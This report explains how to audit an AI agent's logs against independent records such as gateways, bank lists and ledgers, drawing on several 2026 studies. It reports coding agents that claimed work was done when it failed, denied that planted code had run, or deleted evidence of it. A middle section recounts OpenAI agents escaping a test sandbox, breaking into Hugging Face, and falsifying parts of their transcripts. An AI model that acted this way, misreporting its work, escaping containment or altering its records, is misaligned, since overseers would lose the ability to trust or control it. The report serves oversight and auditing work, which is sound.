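A log can be right in every entry and still not support the agent's conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". Each of those steps had happened, but the agent had uploaded the work to a different branch, or version of the project, from the one the user's request concerned. A checker who only confirmed that each step happened would have missed the error, because finding it also required knowing where the work was supposed to go.

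Agents often check their own work, but this is weak protection against false reports. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) found 581 runs in six desktop applications in which the agent reported completion but the saved file failed an independent test. In 569 of those runs, the agent had checked its work in some way. Sometimes the software makes a proper check difficult. One mapping program has a function that sets a symbol's angle but none that reads it back, so the agent can't easily confirm the change.

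Checking only the final state can also miss what happened during a run. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on software projects containing a planted file with the same name as a genuine component, so that a program might run it by mistake. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the problem. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although separate logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times.

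The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the marker, so someone who inspected the project folder afterwards might have found no sign that the code had run. The researchers worked out what had happened by matching the agents' commands with a separate history of file changes.

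## Whether an AI agent's log can be checked without a second record

An auditor often has only the log that the harness wrote. Developers can seal this log with a hash chain or a digital signature, but the seal protects only what the harness has written. Vendors often offer sealed logs as audit trails.

### What hash chains and signatures detect

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

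hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

If someone changes the second entry of a log from "paid $450" to "paid $540", hash 2 no longer matches the entry. If they replace hash 2 as well, hash 3 stops matching, because the program computed it from the old hash 2. They have to recompute every later hash to hide the change.

Resealing a log's chain after an edit takes a computer very little time and requires no secret. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool for AI agents, gives the example of a company that deletes one embarrassing day from its log and reseals the chain, leaving a shorter file that is still consistent.

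Someone outside the company's control can regularly store the number of log entries and the latest hash. If the company later rebuilds the chain, it will no longer match the stored values. Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool, has a financial interest in recommending this because he plans to fund his work by running such a service, but the reasoning is sound.

A digital signature depends on a secret key. Anyone can check that the holder of the key signed the exact text of a log entry, and nobody without the key can forge an entry. But a harness that holds the key can also sign false entries.

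| What goes wrong | Hash chain that only the company keeps | Chain whose latest hash an outsider also stores | Independent record that covers the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits one entry and leaves the hashes alone | Found | Found | Found |
| The company edits an entry and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Found, if the outsider stored a hash after that entry | Found |
| The harness leaves out an event | Missed | Missed | Found |
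| The harness invents an event | Missed | Missed | Found |

### Why no rule can confirm a claim from the log alone

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, address the problem of missing entries with a proof. They consider claims such as "a person approves every external email", which the auditor can find supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule for reaching this verdict is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

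The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, and a person approved both. The claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent sends *a* and *b* with approval and also sends *c* without it. The agent leaves *c* out of its log. The claim is false.
3. The log lists *a* and *b* in both histories.
4. A rule that reads only the log therefore has the same input both times, so it must return the same verdict.
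5. "Supported" would be wrong if *c* was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't. A sound rule can return only "undecidable".

A very capable AI model applying the rule would do no better than a clerk, because the log contains nothing that distinguishes the two histories. Sealing the log doesn't help either, because the signed entries for *a* and *b* are identical in both histories, and so is any hash of them that an outsider has stored.

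Suppose every external email must pass through a mail gateway that another team runs. The gateway's log contains *c* in the second history but not in the first, so an auditor who reads both logs can tell the histories apart. The gateway entry shows only that the email went out. To find out whether anyone approved it, the auditor also needs the approval server's log. If that log is complete for the period and has no approval for *c*, it contradicts the claim.

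#### Refuting is easier than supporting

One unapproved email refutes the claim that every email the agent sent was approved, even if most of the other records are lost. Supporting the claim takes evidence that the records include every email the agent sent and that each one was approved, so a company with poor records can't prove it.

Missing records also limit what an auditor can disprove. If the approval server lost a day's entries, the lack of an approval for an email sent that day doesn't show that nobody approved it. Approvals also need to be recorded independently of the agent. If the only evidence of approval is a confirmation logged by the agent's own software, the records would be the same if nobody had approved the email. They would also be the same if the policy requires approval for a specific recipient but the approval doesn't name one.

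#### What the proof assumes

Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party, which may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. An approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

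The assumption that the agent's side never records an action that didn't happen can fail, because some tools report success without acting. Without it, claims would be even harder to confirm, because more histories would fit the same log. Some refutations would also be weaker, since an entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the email was sent.

The assumption about independent writers is also doubtful in practice. A gateway can break down for an hour, and someone may know a route around it. The proof shows that an independent record is useful where nothing else rules out an unlogged action, but it does not show that any particular record is enough.

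An auditor could object that the standard is too strict, because it requires a sound rule, one that is never wrong, while auditors normally accept strong evidence short of proof. Someone who has read the harness's code and seen that it logs each message before sending it has good reason to expect a complete log. Zhao and colleagues allow for this, since they describe an independent record as one way to rule out unlogged actions, but not the only one. They also set aside sampling and materiality, and they constructed their example without running an agent. How much an auditor should worry therefore depends on how often real logs are wrong and whether a careful reader would notice.

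Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but it doesn't specify who should write the records. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

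### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well people, AI models and an independent record can check the logs of coding agents. They first looked for safeguards in sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks only add entries to their logs, and one of these also computes its own checksum. The other thirteen have neither safeguard.

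Claude Sonnet 5, an AI model, read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. DeepSeek, a model from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. Four of the frameworks had five or fewer changes in the past year, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The result is therefore good evidence about open frameworks, but not about every agent in use.

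#### False logs with valid hash chains

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This result is expected from how hash chains work, so the test demonstrates the weakness but does not measure how often harnesses write false logs.

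The researchers found better evidence on this question by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. In one run the model sent three at once. SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single request, then saved a log that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. It also omits these exchanges from the log when it rejects part of a request. Logs from 19 of the 28 SWE-agent runs with the model GPT-5.5 lacked requests that the model had made, although nobody had altered the software.

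Every entry in such a log may be true, and nothing in it shows that requests are missing. SWE-agent refused those requests, so the log probably doesn't omit anything the agent did. It does omit what the model tried to do, which an investigator would want to know if, for example, a refused request was to delete a customer's files.

The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs, or about 9 percent, would mislead a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, so the percentage is weak evidence about agents in general.

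#### How well readers noticed changes

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks. Eight recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Each harness ran each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each.

The researchers took 115 of the resulting logs and made one change in a copy of each. They removed an item, rewrote one (for example, by turning a failed test into a pass) or invented one. They refined the changes until a model comparing both versions side by side couldn't pick out the altered one more often than chance. The results therefore apply to careful changes, and clumsy ones might be easier to catch.

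Three AI models and a panel of people then read the logs one at a time:

| Reader | Altered logs that the reader called altered | Clean logs that the reader called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean logs. Claude had the best balance between detection and false alarms, but it still missed about half of the alterations. Even its 5 percent false alarm rate would be a problem if alterations were rare. If 100 of 10,000 logs were altered, Claude would flag about 49 of the altered logs and about 495 clean ones.

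Omissions were especially hard to notice. In the test with aider, the researchers asked two models directly whether each log was a faithful account, and neither could tell logs with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude called 5 of 13 honest logs unfaithful and 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply. DeepSeek called 11 of 14 honest logs unfaithful and 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply.

Claude did much better with invented sentences, flagging all 14 when the researchers asked whether the log was faithful. But when they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An investigator who uses a model to summarise logs should therefore also ask it whether the log looks false, although that won't help with omissions.

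Logs are still useful. The three models correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs when they had the log, compared with 17 percent or less when they had only the final code. However, they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their quotations that were corroborated, meaning based on something other than the agent's own words.

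#### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues built the independent record as a ledger outside the harness. One part recorded every message between the harness and the model, and the other recorded which programs started and which files changed. A harness can't do its work without producing these events, so it can't easily keep them out of the ledger.

A program compared the two records in both directions, much as an auditor does when vouching and tracing. It reported items found only in the ledger as omissions from the log, and items found only in the log as inventions or rewrites.

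| Logs tested | Alterations found | Clean logs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| aider's 28 false logs | 28 of 28 | Not tested |
| Claude runs, on which the researchers wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, held out while they wrote the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, after extra exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
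| Later runs with the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The rules need exemptions because a harness legitimately adds some text, such as error messages. With the exemptions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rules flagged 37 of 115 clean logs from the DeepSeek runs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so the ledger of messages doesn't contain it. The researchers then widened the exemptions, and the number fell to 1. They had already seen the logs when they made this change, so the lower figure isn't a fair estimate of the false alarm rate.

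The GPT-5.5 runs are much better evidence because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check for invented or rewritten items flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged some of SWE-agent's logs, which were missing requests. By the formula for clean samples, no false alarms in 84 logs supports a false alarm rate below about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The formula assumes a random sample, but these runs repeated the same fourteen tasks. The rules were also strict enough that the program flagged all 199 clean logs from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs when it compared each with the ledger of a different run.

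#### What the ledger missed

The program missed 17 alterations in the Claude runs, 15 of them in SWE-agent's logs, where the researchers had run the comparison in only one direction. In the DeepSeek runs it missed five inventions. Three repeated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the log that the rules didn't cover. In the GPT-5.5 runs it missed one rewrite, which was in a final tool result, which the exemptions leave out.

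The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write invented log items that would pass the check. It made 100 attempts in two rounds. None of the 65 with new text passed the original check, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did, because one ledger item could match several log items. A company has the same problem if it lets one delivery note match two receipts. After the first round, the researchers changed the rule so that each ledger item could match only one log item, and this stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

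A ledger of messages can contain the same false result as the log. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for any failed test to appear as a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the recorded messages agreed with the log. But the ledger also held the test program's exit status, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed. An exit status can't be used to check the rest of a program's output.

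The AI readers named the fault correctly about as often with the ledger as without it. They were not asked to look for alterations when they had the ledger, so the experiment shows the value of comparing the records item by item, not of simply giving readers another record.

#### The limits of a sandbox

The ledger worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the researchers controlled every connection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the only connection out of the sandbox went through the program that recorded the messages, and the harness couldn't write to the ledger. Companies that give an agent access to email, payment systems and the web will find it harder to route every connection through one recording program. Even a complete ledger of messages wouldn't show whether a supplier had received an order.

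The experiment also assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest, since that person could rewrite the ledger. To check the ledger, the researchers compared it with the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every call matched exactly. An auditor could do the same wherever the provider stores calls, but these copies cover only messages, not what the agent did with its tools.

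Storage is a smaller obstacle. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checks, and the researchers' version used 2.78 times. But the tasks were all programming tasks that lasted no more than seven minutes, so the ledger's resource use and accuracy for an agent that works for days remain unknown.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and the agents were looking for a way to pass the test. The case shows what different records contributed when the sandbox failed.

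The published dates seem to conflict, mainly because they refer to different events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; they let it continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
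| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 9–13 July | Period covered by the agents' actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
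| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

#### Who had the revealing record

An automated system at Hugging Face detected the intrusion by connecting several warning signs in the company's own security data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). That data came from outside OpenAI, so it didn't depend on what the agents or their harness had logged. It showed what had happened to Hugging Face's systems, but not who was responsible.

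OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a company that might itself have been a victim. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) later said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is less precise and could suggest that the company found the attack on its own.

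OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack a week after they had finished compromising Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Neither company's records were enough alone, because Hugging Face's showed the actions but not which developer's agents had taken them, and OpenAI's showed its agents misbehaving but not which other systems they had accessed. The companies connected the two sets of records by matching specific identifiers, as an accountant matches delivery note numbers.

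#### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI already had records that pointed to a problem. After the alert on 27 June, its responders connected the activity to the test and the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. A second record would not have fixed this, because people responded poorly to the evidence they had.

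#### Which logs survived

Hugging Face's first announcement refers to the "full" log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 events. Its later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), uses more careful wording and describes about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". Hugging Face recovered them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, then compared them with its own platform logs. The comparison is a good test of whether the logged actions happened, but it can't show that the list is complete, especially for actions that never involved Hugging Face's systems.

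The agents might also have been able to change some of Hugging Face's own logs. According to OpenAI, they gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of the company's groups of servers, where those logs were kept.

Rebuilding the affected service at OpenAI in early July wiped the agents' first message board, although the company had preserved the old service's storage. To investigate the attack itself, two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the data left out a small fraction of the activity and that the times in its charts had to be reconstructed. In tests, agents that could write to their own logs have altered them.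 METR found falsified passages, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and took no payment apart from free use of its models for their experiments. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and when the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a larger set. They could independently challenge OpenAI's interpretation of the transcripts, but they had limited means of finding any that it had failed to provide. Hugging Face's logs offer a separate check on what reached Hugging Face, but the published accounts of most of what the agents did inside OpenAI depend on OpenAI's own records.

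## Reconciling an AI agent's log step by step

A company that deploys an agent can decide in advance what it wants to be able to prove about the agent and arrange for someone other than the agent to keep the necessary records, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident has to work with whatever records survive.

### Stating the claim

Companies often describe their agents in sentences such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't say what counts as approval, which months it covers or where the evidence is. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only when the company has specified four things:

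- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

In one example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm rewrites its claim to say that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a permission, called a grant, before the agent sends the email. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

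Unlike the original sentence, the rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent can disclose just as much in the body of a message. If the firm passes the check, it should publish the narrower wording, because a customer who reads "every external email" next to a successful audit will think the audit also covered emails without attachments.

As in any audit test, the firm should fix the decision rule before anyone opens the records, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a click in the chat window counts as approval. The policy's version number also matters, because if the firm tightened the policy on 15 March, the checker has to judge an email from 10 March by the older rule.

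A single proven violation is enough to contradict a claim that all of the agent's actions complied. The checker can support the claim only if the records are complete and show that every action complied. If the checker can neither contradict nor support the claim from the records, it is undecidable, and the checker names the record that would have settled it.

### Finding a second record for each action

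Next, the checker lists every kind of action that could do harm. The tools in the agent's configuration are a starting point, but an agent with command-line access may be able to send an email without an email tool. The list should therefore also include actions made possible by the passwords and keys the agent holds and the network connections it can open.

The company also needs a list of its agents, because nobody will reconcile the log of an agent that isn't on it. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), a short guide for management, warns that a complete inventory is hard to compile when staff across a company create agents on their own.

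For each kind of action, the checker then looks for a record that the agent and its harness don't write:

| Action | Independent record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Mail gateway's delivery log | Whether anyone approved it |
| Making a payment | Bank's list of payments, with the login used for each | Whether the company owed the money |
| Starting or deleting cloud machines | Cloud provider's activity log | What ran on the machines |
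| Getting a person's approval | Log of the authorisation server, which issues grants | What the person understood |
| Ordering goods | Supplier's list of orders, then a count on delivery | Whether anyone needed the goods |
| Changing a customer's details | Database's own change log, if another team controls it | Whether the new details are right |

The best record to check the log against is usually the one closest to the action's effect. For orders, the supplier's own list is better than the log of a gateway between the agent and its tools, because the gateway would record a tool's false success message just as the harness does.

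Public descriptions of agents seldom mention this kind of check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 4 clearly described validation that was independent of the agent. The researchers chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so we can't tell from these numbers how many agents lack an independent check. Buyers will probably have to ask whether an agent has one.

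### Making the records comparable

Every record of an action should carry the same reference. Without a shared reference, the checker has to match emails by time and recipient, and can easily confuse two messages sent to the same client a minute apart. It is safer if a component outside the agent's control issues the reference. An agent that chose its own could reuse an approved email's reference for an unapproved one, so the gateway should also reject any reference it has already received.

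The records need the full arguments of each action, the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient, the amount and the account number. A log entry that contains only "email sent" could match almost any delivery. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states formally that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

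The full arguments of a tool call can include personal data. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that stores only a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. This works well for attachments, because the gateway can hash the file it delivers and the checker can compare the two hashes. Hashes are less suitable for payments, because "$5,000" and "$5,000.00" have different hashes and a harmless difference in format looks like a different payment. If the amounts do differ, the checker can't tell by how much.

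Hashing also protects less than it seems to, because someone who knows the company's suppliers and the usual amounts can hash likely combinations until one matches. A better compromise is to keep the few fields needed for matching readable, limit who can see them, and hash the rest.

### Matching and reporting

The matching itself works as it does for stock or cash, with one extra comparison for approvals:

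1. Take both records for the same period and confirm that neither has a gap.
2. Pair the entries by reference, then compare their arguments.
3. Investigate every entry that appears in only one record.
4. Look for the required approval for each action, including actions that are missing from the agent's log.
5. Reach a finding for each action, and only then a verdict on the claim.

An ordinary program can do most of this. If the company uses another AI agent to explain the leftover items, that agent should preferably run on a different model. KPMG points out that a flaw in a model can affect every agent that uses it, so a reviewing agent might accept the first agent's bad explanation.

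### Four emails

Zhao and colleagues use invented records to work through the firm's March claim. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the firm has a copy of the latest hash. The team that manages staff accounts exports the authorisation server's log, and the IT department exports the mail gateway's log.

The checker begins with the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it sent in March.

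Email tx-19 complied with the policy. The authorisation server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery one second later. All three records name the same recipient, and the gateway's own hash of the attachment matches the hash of the approved document. A different hash would have meant that the agent sent a different document from the one the person approved.

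On 6 March the agent sent an email, tx-23, to a press address, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window, but no grant. The authorisation server's log has no grant covering the email either, and that log is complete for the time when someone could have issued one. Tx-23 therefore broke the policy and contradicts the claim for the whole of March.

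The evidence that the user clicked the button comes from the agent's own software, and P-7 requires a grant. The user may well have clicked it and wanted the email sent. The verdict does not settle what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

The agent's log has neither a grant nor a shared reference for email tx-31, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving it to new storage. The grant may have existed, so the checker can't report a violation. The finding for this email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

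The result depends on which hour of records the firm lost. P-7 allows people to approve a batch in advance, so a gap shortly before tx-23 could have contained a grant for that email too. The checker would then have had to call tx-23 undecidable as well, and nothing would have contradicted the March claim.

Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened. A firm could exploit this by losing logs that would embarrass it. A customer could settle the question in a contract, for example by treating more than a few emails a month that can't be verified either way as a breach.

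The last email is missing from the agent's log. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid, but it lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. Someone at the firm may have deleted the entry and resealed the chain, or a person may have sent the email from the agent's account. The server has no matching grant, but the checker can't say that the agent broke the policy without knowing whether the agent sent the email.

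Even without tx-23, the March claim would lack support until the checker had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant. Based on this case, the firm should have the harness log the shared reference every time, the gateway record which program sent each email, and an outside party store the latest hash of the agent's log. The gateway should also check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped tx-23.

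The procedure still needs testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and resealing what remains. Researchers could then count how often checkers reach the right verdict and how often they wrongly report a violation.

### 412 payments in one record and 415 in the other

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. In one month its log lists 412 payments, while the bank's list for the same account shows 415. A program matches 409 payments across the two lists by reference, amount and receiving account.

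| | Payments |
|---|---|
| **Agent's log** | **412** |
| Settled after the cut-off | −2 |
| Rejected by the bank | −1 |
| Made by other users of the account | +4 |
| Made with the agent's credentials but missing from its log | +2 |
| **Bank's list** | **415** |

The totals differ by only 3, but 9 payments need an explanation, because 3 appear only in the log and 6 only at the bank. Someone who looked for three missing payments could find three of the four made by other users, conclude the gap was harmless, and stop.

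The two late payments should appear on the bank's next list, and the checker has to confirm that they do. The rejected payment needs more work. If the agent's log records it as paid, the entry is false and a supplier is still waiting for money. If the log records only that the bank accepted the instruction, the entry is true but someone needs to add the rejection. In either case, the checker should find out whether the agent tried again and whether the supplier was paid exactly once.

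The bank's records show that four payments came from other logins. This explains why they aren't in the agent's log, but it doesn't show that they were legitimate. The checker passes them to whoever reconciles those users' payments.

The two payments made with the agent's credentials are the most serious. There are several possible causes:

- The harness dropped the entries.
- The bank's reply came too late, so the harness recorded nothing and the agent paid again. The checker would then find another payment to the same supplier for the same amount among the 409 matched ones.
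- A person or another program used the agent's credentials.

If the company doesn't recognise the receiving account, it should block the credentials first and look for the cause afterwards.

The verdict depends on how the company worded its claim. The two payments missing from the log contradict the claim that "the log lists every payment made with the agent's credentials". The checker can't judge the claim that "the log lists every payment the agent made" until someone establishes who used the credentials for those two payments. If the credentials also work for a second bank account, the checker needs that account's list of payments too before supporting either claim.

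Even the 409 matched payments may include some that the company didn't owe, for example because the agent accepted a forged invoice as genuine. To find those, the checker has to compare the payments with orders, delivery notes and approvals.

### Design choices that affect the check

#### Separate credentials

If the agent had shared a login with the company's staff, the bank's list would have shown six payments that looked the same, and the checker couldn't have told the four from the two. The fourth email can't be settled for the same reason. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail and suggests asking vendors whether agents have their own user IDs.

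Giving every agent its own credentials is fairly easy and simplifies most of the other steps, but it gets harder when one agent hands work to another. The gateway that Nian and colleagues describe records which agent made a request and in which session, but not the full chain of agents and people that led to it. A company can reduce the problem by issuing a temporary credential for each delegated task and recording who asked for it.

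#### Routes around the gateway

A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't reach outside systems except through the gateway. The most reliable way to ensure this is to have only the gateway hold the bank or email password, so the agent can't connect on its own. Instructing the agent to use the gateway is much less reliable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing long-running agents, likewise requires the tool gateway to enforce all permissions, because a limit that exists only in the prompt doesn't bind the agent.

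An auditor can test this by trying to reach the mail server directly from inside the agent's environment. The attempt should fail, and the auditor should repeat it after every change to the network or the agent's tools. The auditor should also look for forgotten routes, such as an old key that still works or a website form that sends email.

#### Delay and false alarms

Sending every action through another component takes time, but probably not enough to matter. Nian and colleagues report delays for Aegis, a gateway that examines each tool request before it runs and then signs a record of it. Over 1,000 consecutive requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of requests. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, 200 requests would add less than two seconds to an agent's run.

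These figures don't include the time a person takes to approve a request, which could be hours. They also come from a single tool that some of the same researchers built. In their tests, Aegis stopped all 48 attacks they had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless requests. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless requests a day would trigger about 12 false alarms, which would probably burden a company more than the milliseconds of delay.

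#### Retention and privacy

Both records have to last as long as someone might question the claim. If the harness keeps its log for a year but the mail gateway deletes entries after 90 days, about nine months of the agent's log can't be checked against the gateway's. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and 6 months for others, and gives 6 months as the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems.

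A second record also duplicates sensitive information. Zhao and colleagues would keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limit who can access them and how long they are stored. For the March claim, those fields are the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not the text of the emails. Shi and DiFranzo add that different readers need different views of the same action. A developer may need every step, while a person whose booking an agent cancelled may need only a record of the cancellation, the authority the company claimed for it, and a way to challenge it.

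People can sometimes demand that a company erase their data. In Sharif's format, the company then replaces the log entry with a marker that keeps the old entry's hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. A dishonest company could use a marker to remove an awkward entry, so the checker should compare the markers with a separate list of erasure requests.

#### Actions with no outside trace

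Some of an agent's work leaves little or no record outside the harness. If an agent reads a contract and decides that a clause is harmless, no bank or gateway records the decision. A file server run by another team can record that the agent opened the contract, and the model provider may have a copy of the text the model received, but neither shows whether the agent assessed the clause properly.

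For this kind of work, a checker can repeat a sample of the reviews or plant a few bad clauses and see whether the agent reports them. That tests the quality of the work but doesn't confirm each entry in the log. The company should list such actions as uncheckable in its published claim, because readers will otherwise assume that the reconciliation covered them.

### How often to check

An agent can make more payments in an hour than a clerk makes in a month, so a monthly comparison may come much too late. How soon a company can compare the records depends on when the second one arrives. It can compare its log with the mail gateway's every few minutes and with a bank's list every day. If a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse, the company should have the gateway check for approval before the action.

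If staff can't run every check every day, they have to choose. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a formula for this choice. If *s* is the chance that a check catches a given fault, the chance that at least one of several checks catches it is

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃) …

The company picks the checks that make this figure as high as possible within its budget. Suppose it has five hours a day and three possible checks:

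| Check | Chance of catching the fault | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's list | 60% | 3 |
| Gateway's log | 50% | 2 |
| Review of a few reports | 30% | 1 |

The proposal is to select checks one at a time, starting with the one that has the greatest benefit per hour. Here that means the reports and then the gateway, which leaves two hours, too few for the bank's list. The combined chance is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent. Choosing the bank's list and the gateway instead uses all five hours and gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent. When there are only a few checks, trying every combination is easy. The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, so it overstates the benefit of two checks that rely on the same record.

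The same proposal calls for varying the checks at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are worthless against an agent that tries to game them. This is true of partial checks but much less true of a full comparison. If staff always examine only Monday's emails, an agent could misbehave on Tuesdays. But if staff match every payment against the bank's list at the end of the day, an agent can't remove a payment from that list, even if it knows the check is coming.

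#### When waiting improves the evidence

More frequent checks aren't always better when the evidence from each task is weak. The theoretical paper *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models an overseer who reviews an agent's work in blocks of *n* tasks and restricts the agent if any task in the block triggers a warning. A longer block gives the overseer more chances to see a warning but delays any restriction.

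In the model, a weaker monitor gives a warning on 40 percent of tasks when the agent misbehaves. Let *L* be what the agent loses if the overseer restricts it, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, show how much a penalty loses its force with each task that passes. The threat of restriction then deters misbehaviour only if the agent's gain is no larger than

δ^*n* × (1 − 0.6^*n*) × *L*

A stronger monitor gives a warning on about 73 percent of such tasks. If δ is 0.9, the largest gain that each monitor can deter, as a share of *L*, is:

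| Tasks in each block | Weaker monitor | Stronger monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 66% |
| 2 | 52% | 75% |
| 3 | 57% | 72% |
| 5 | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |

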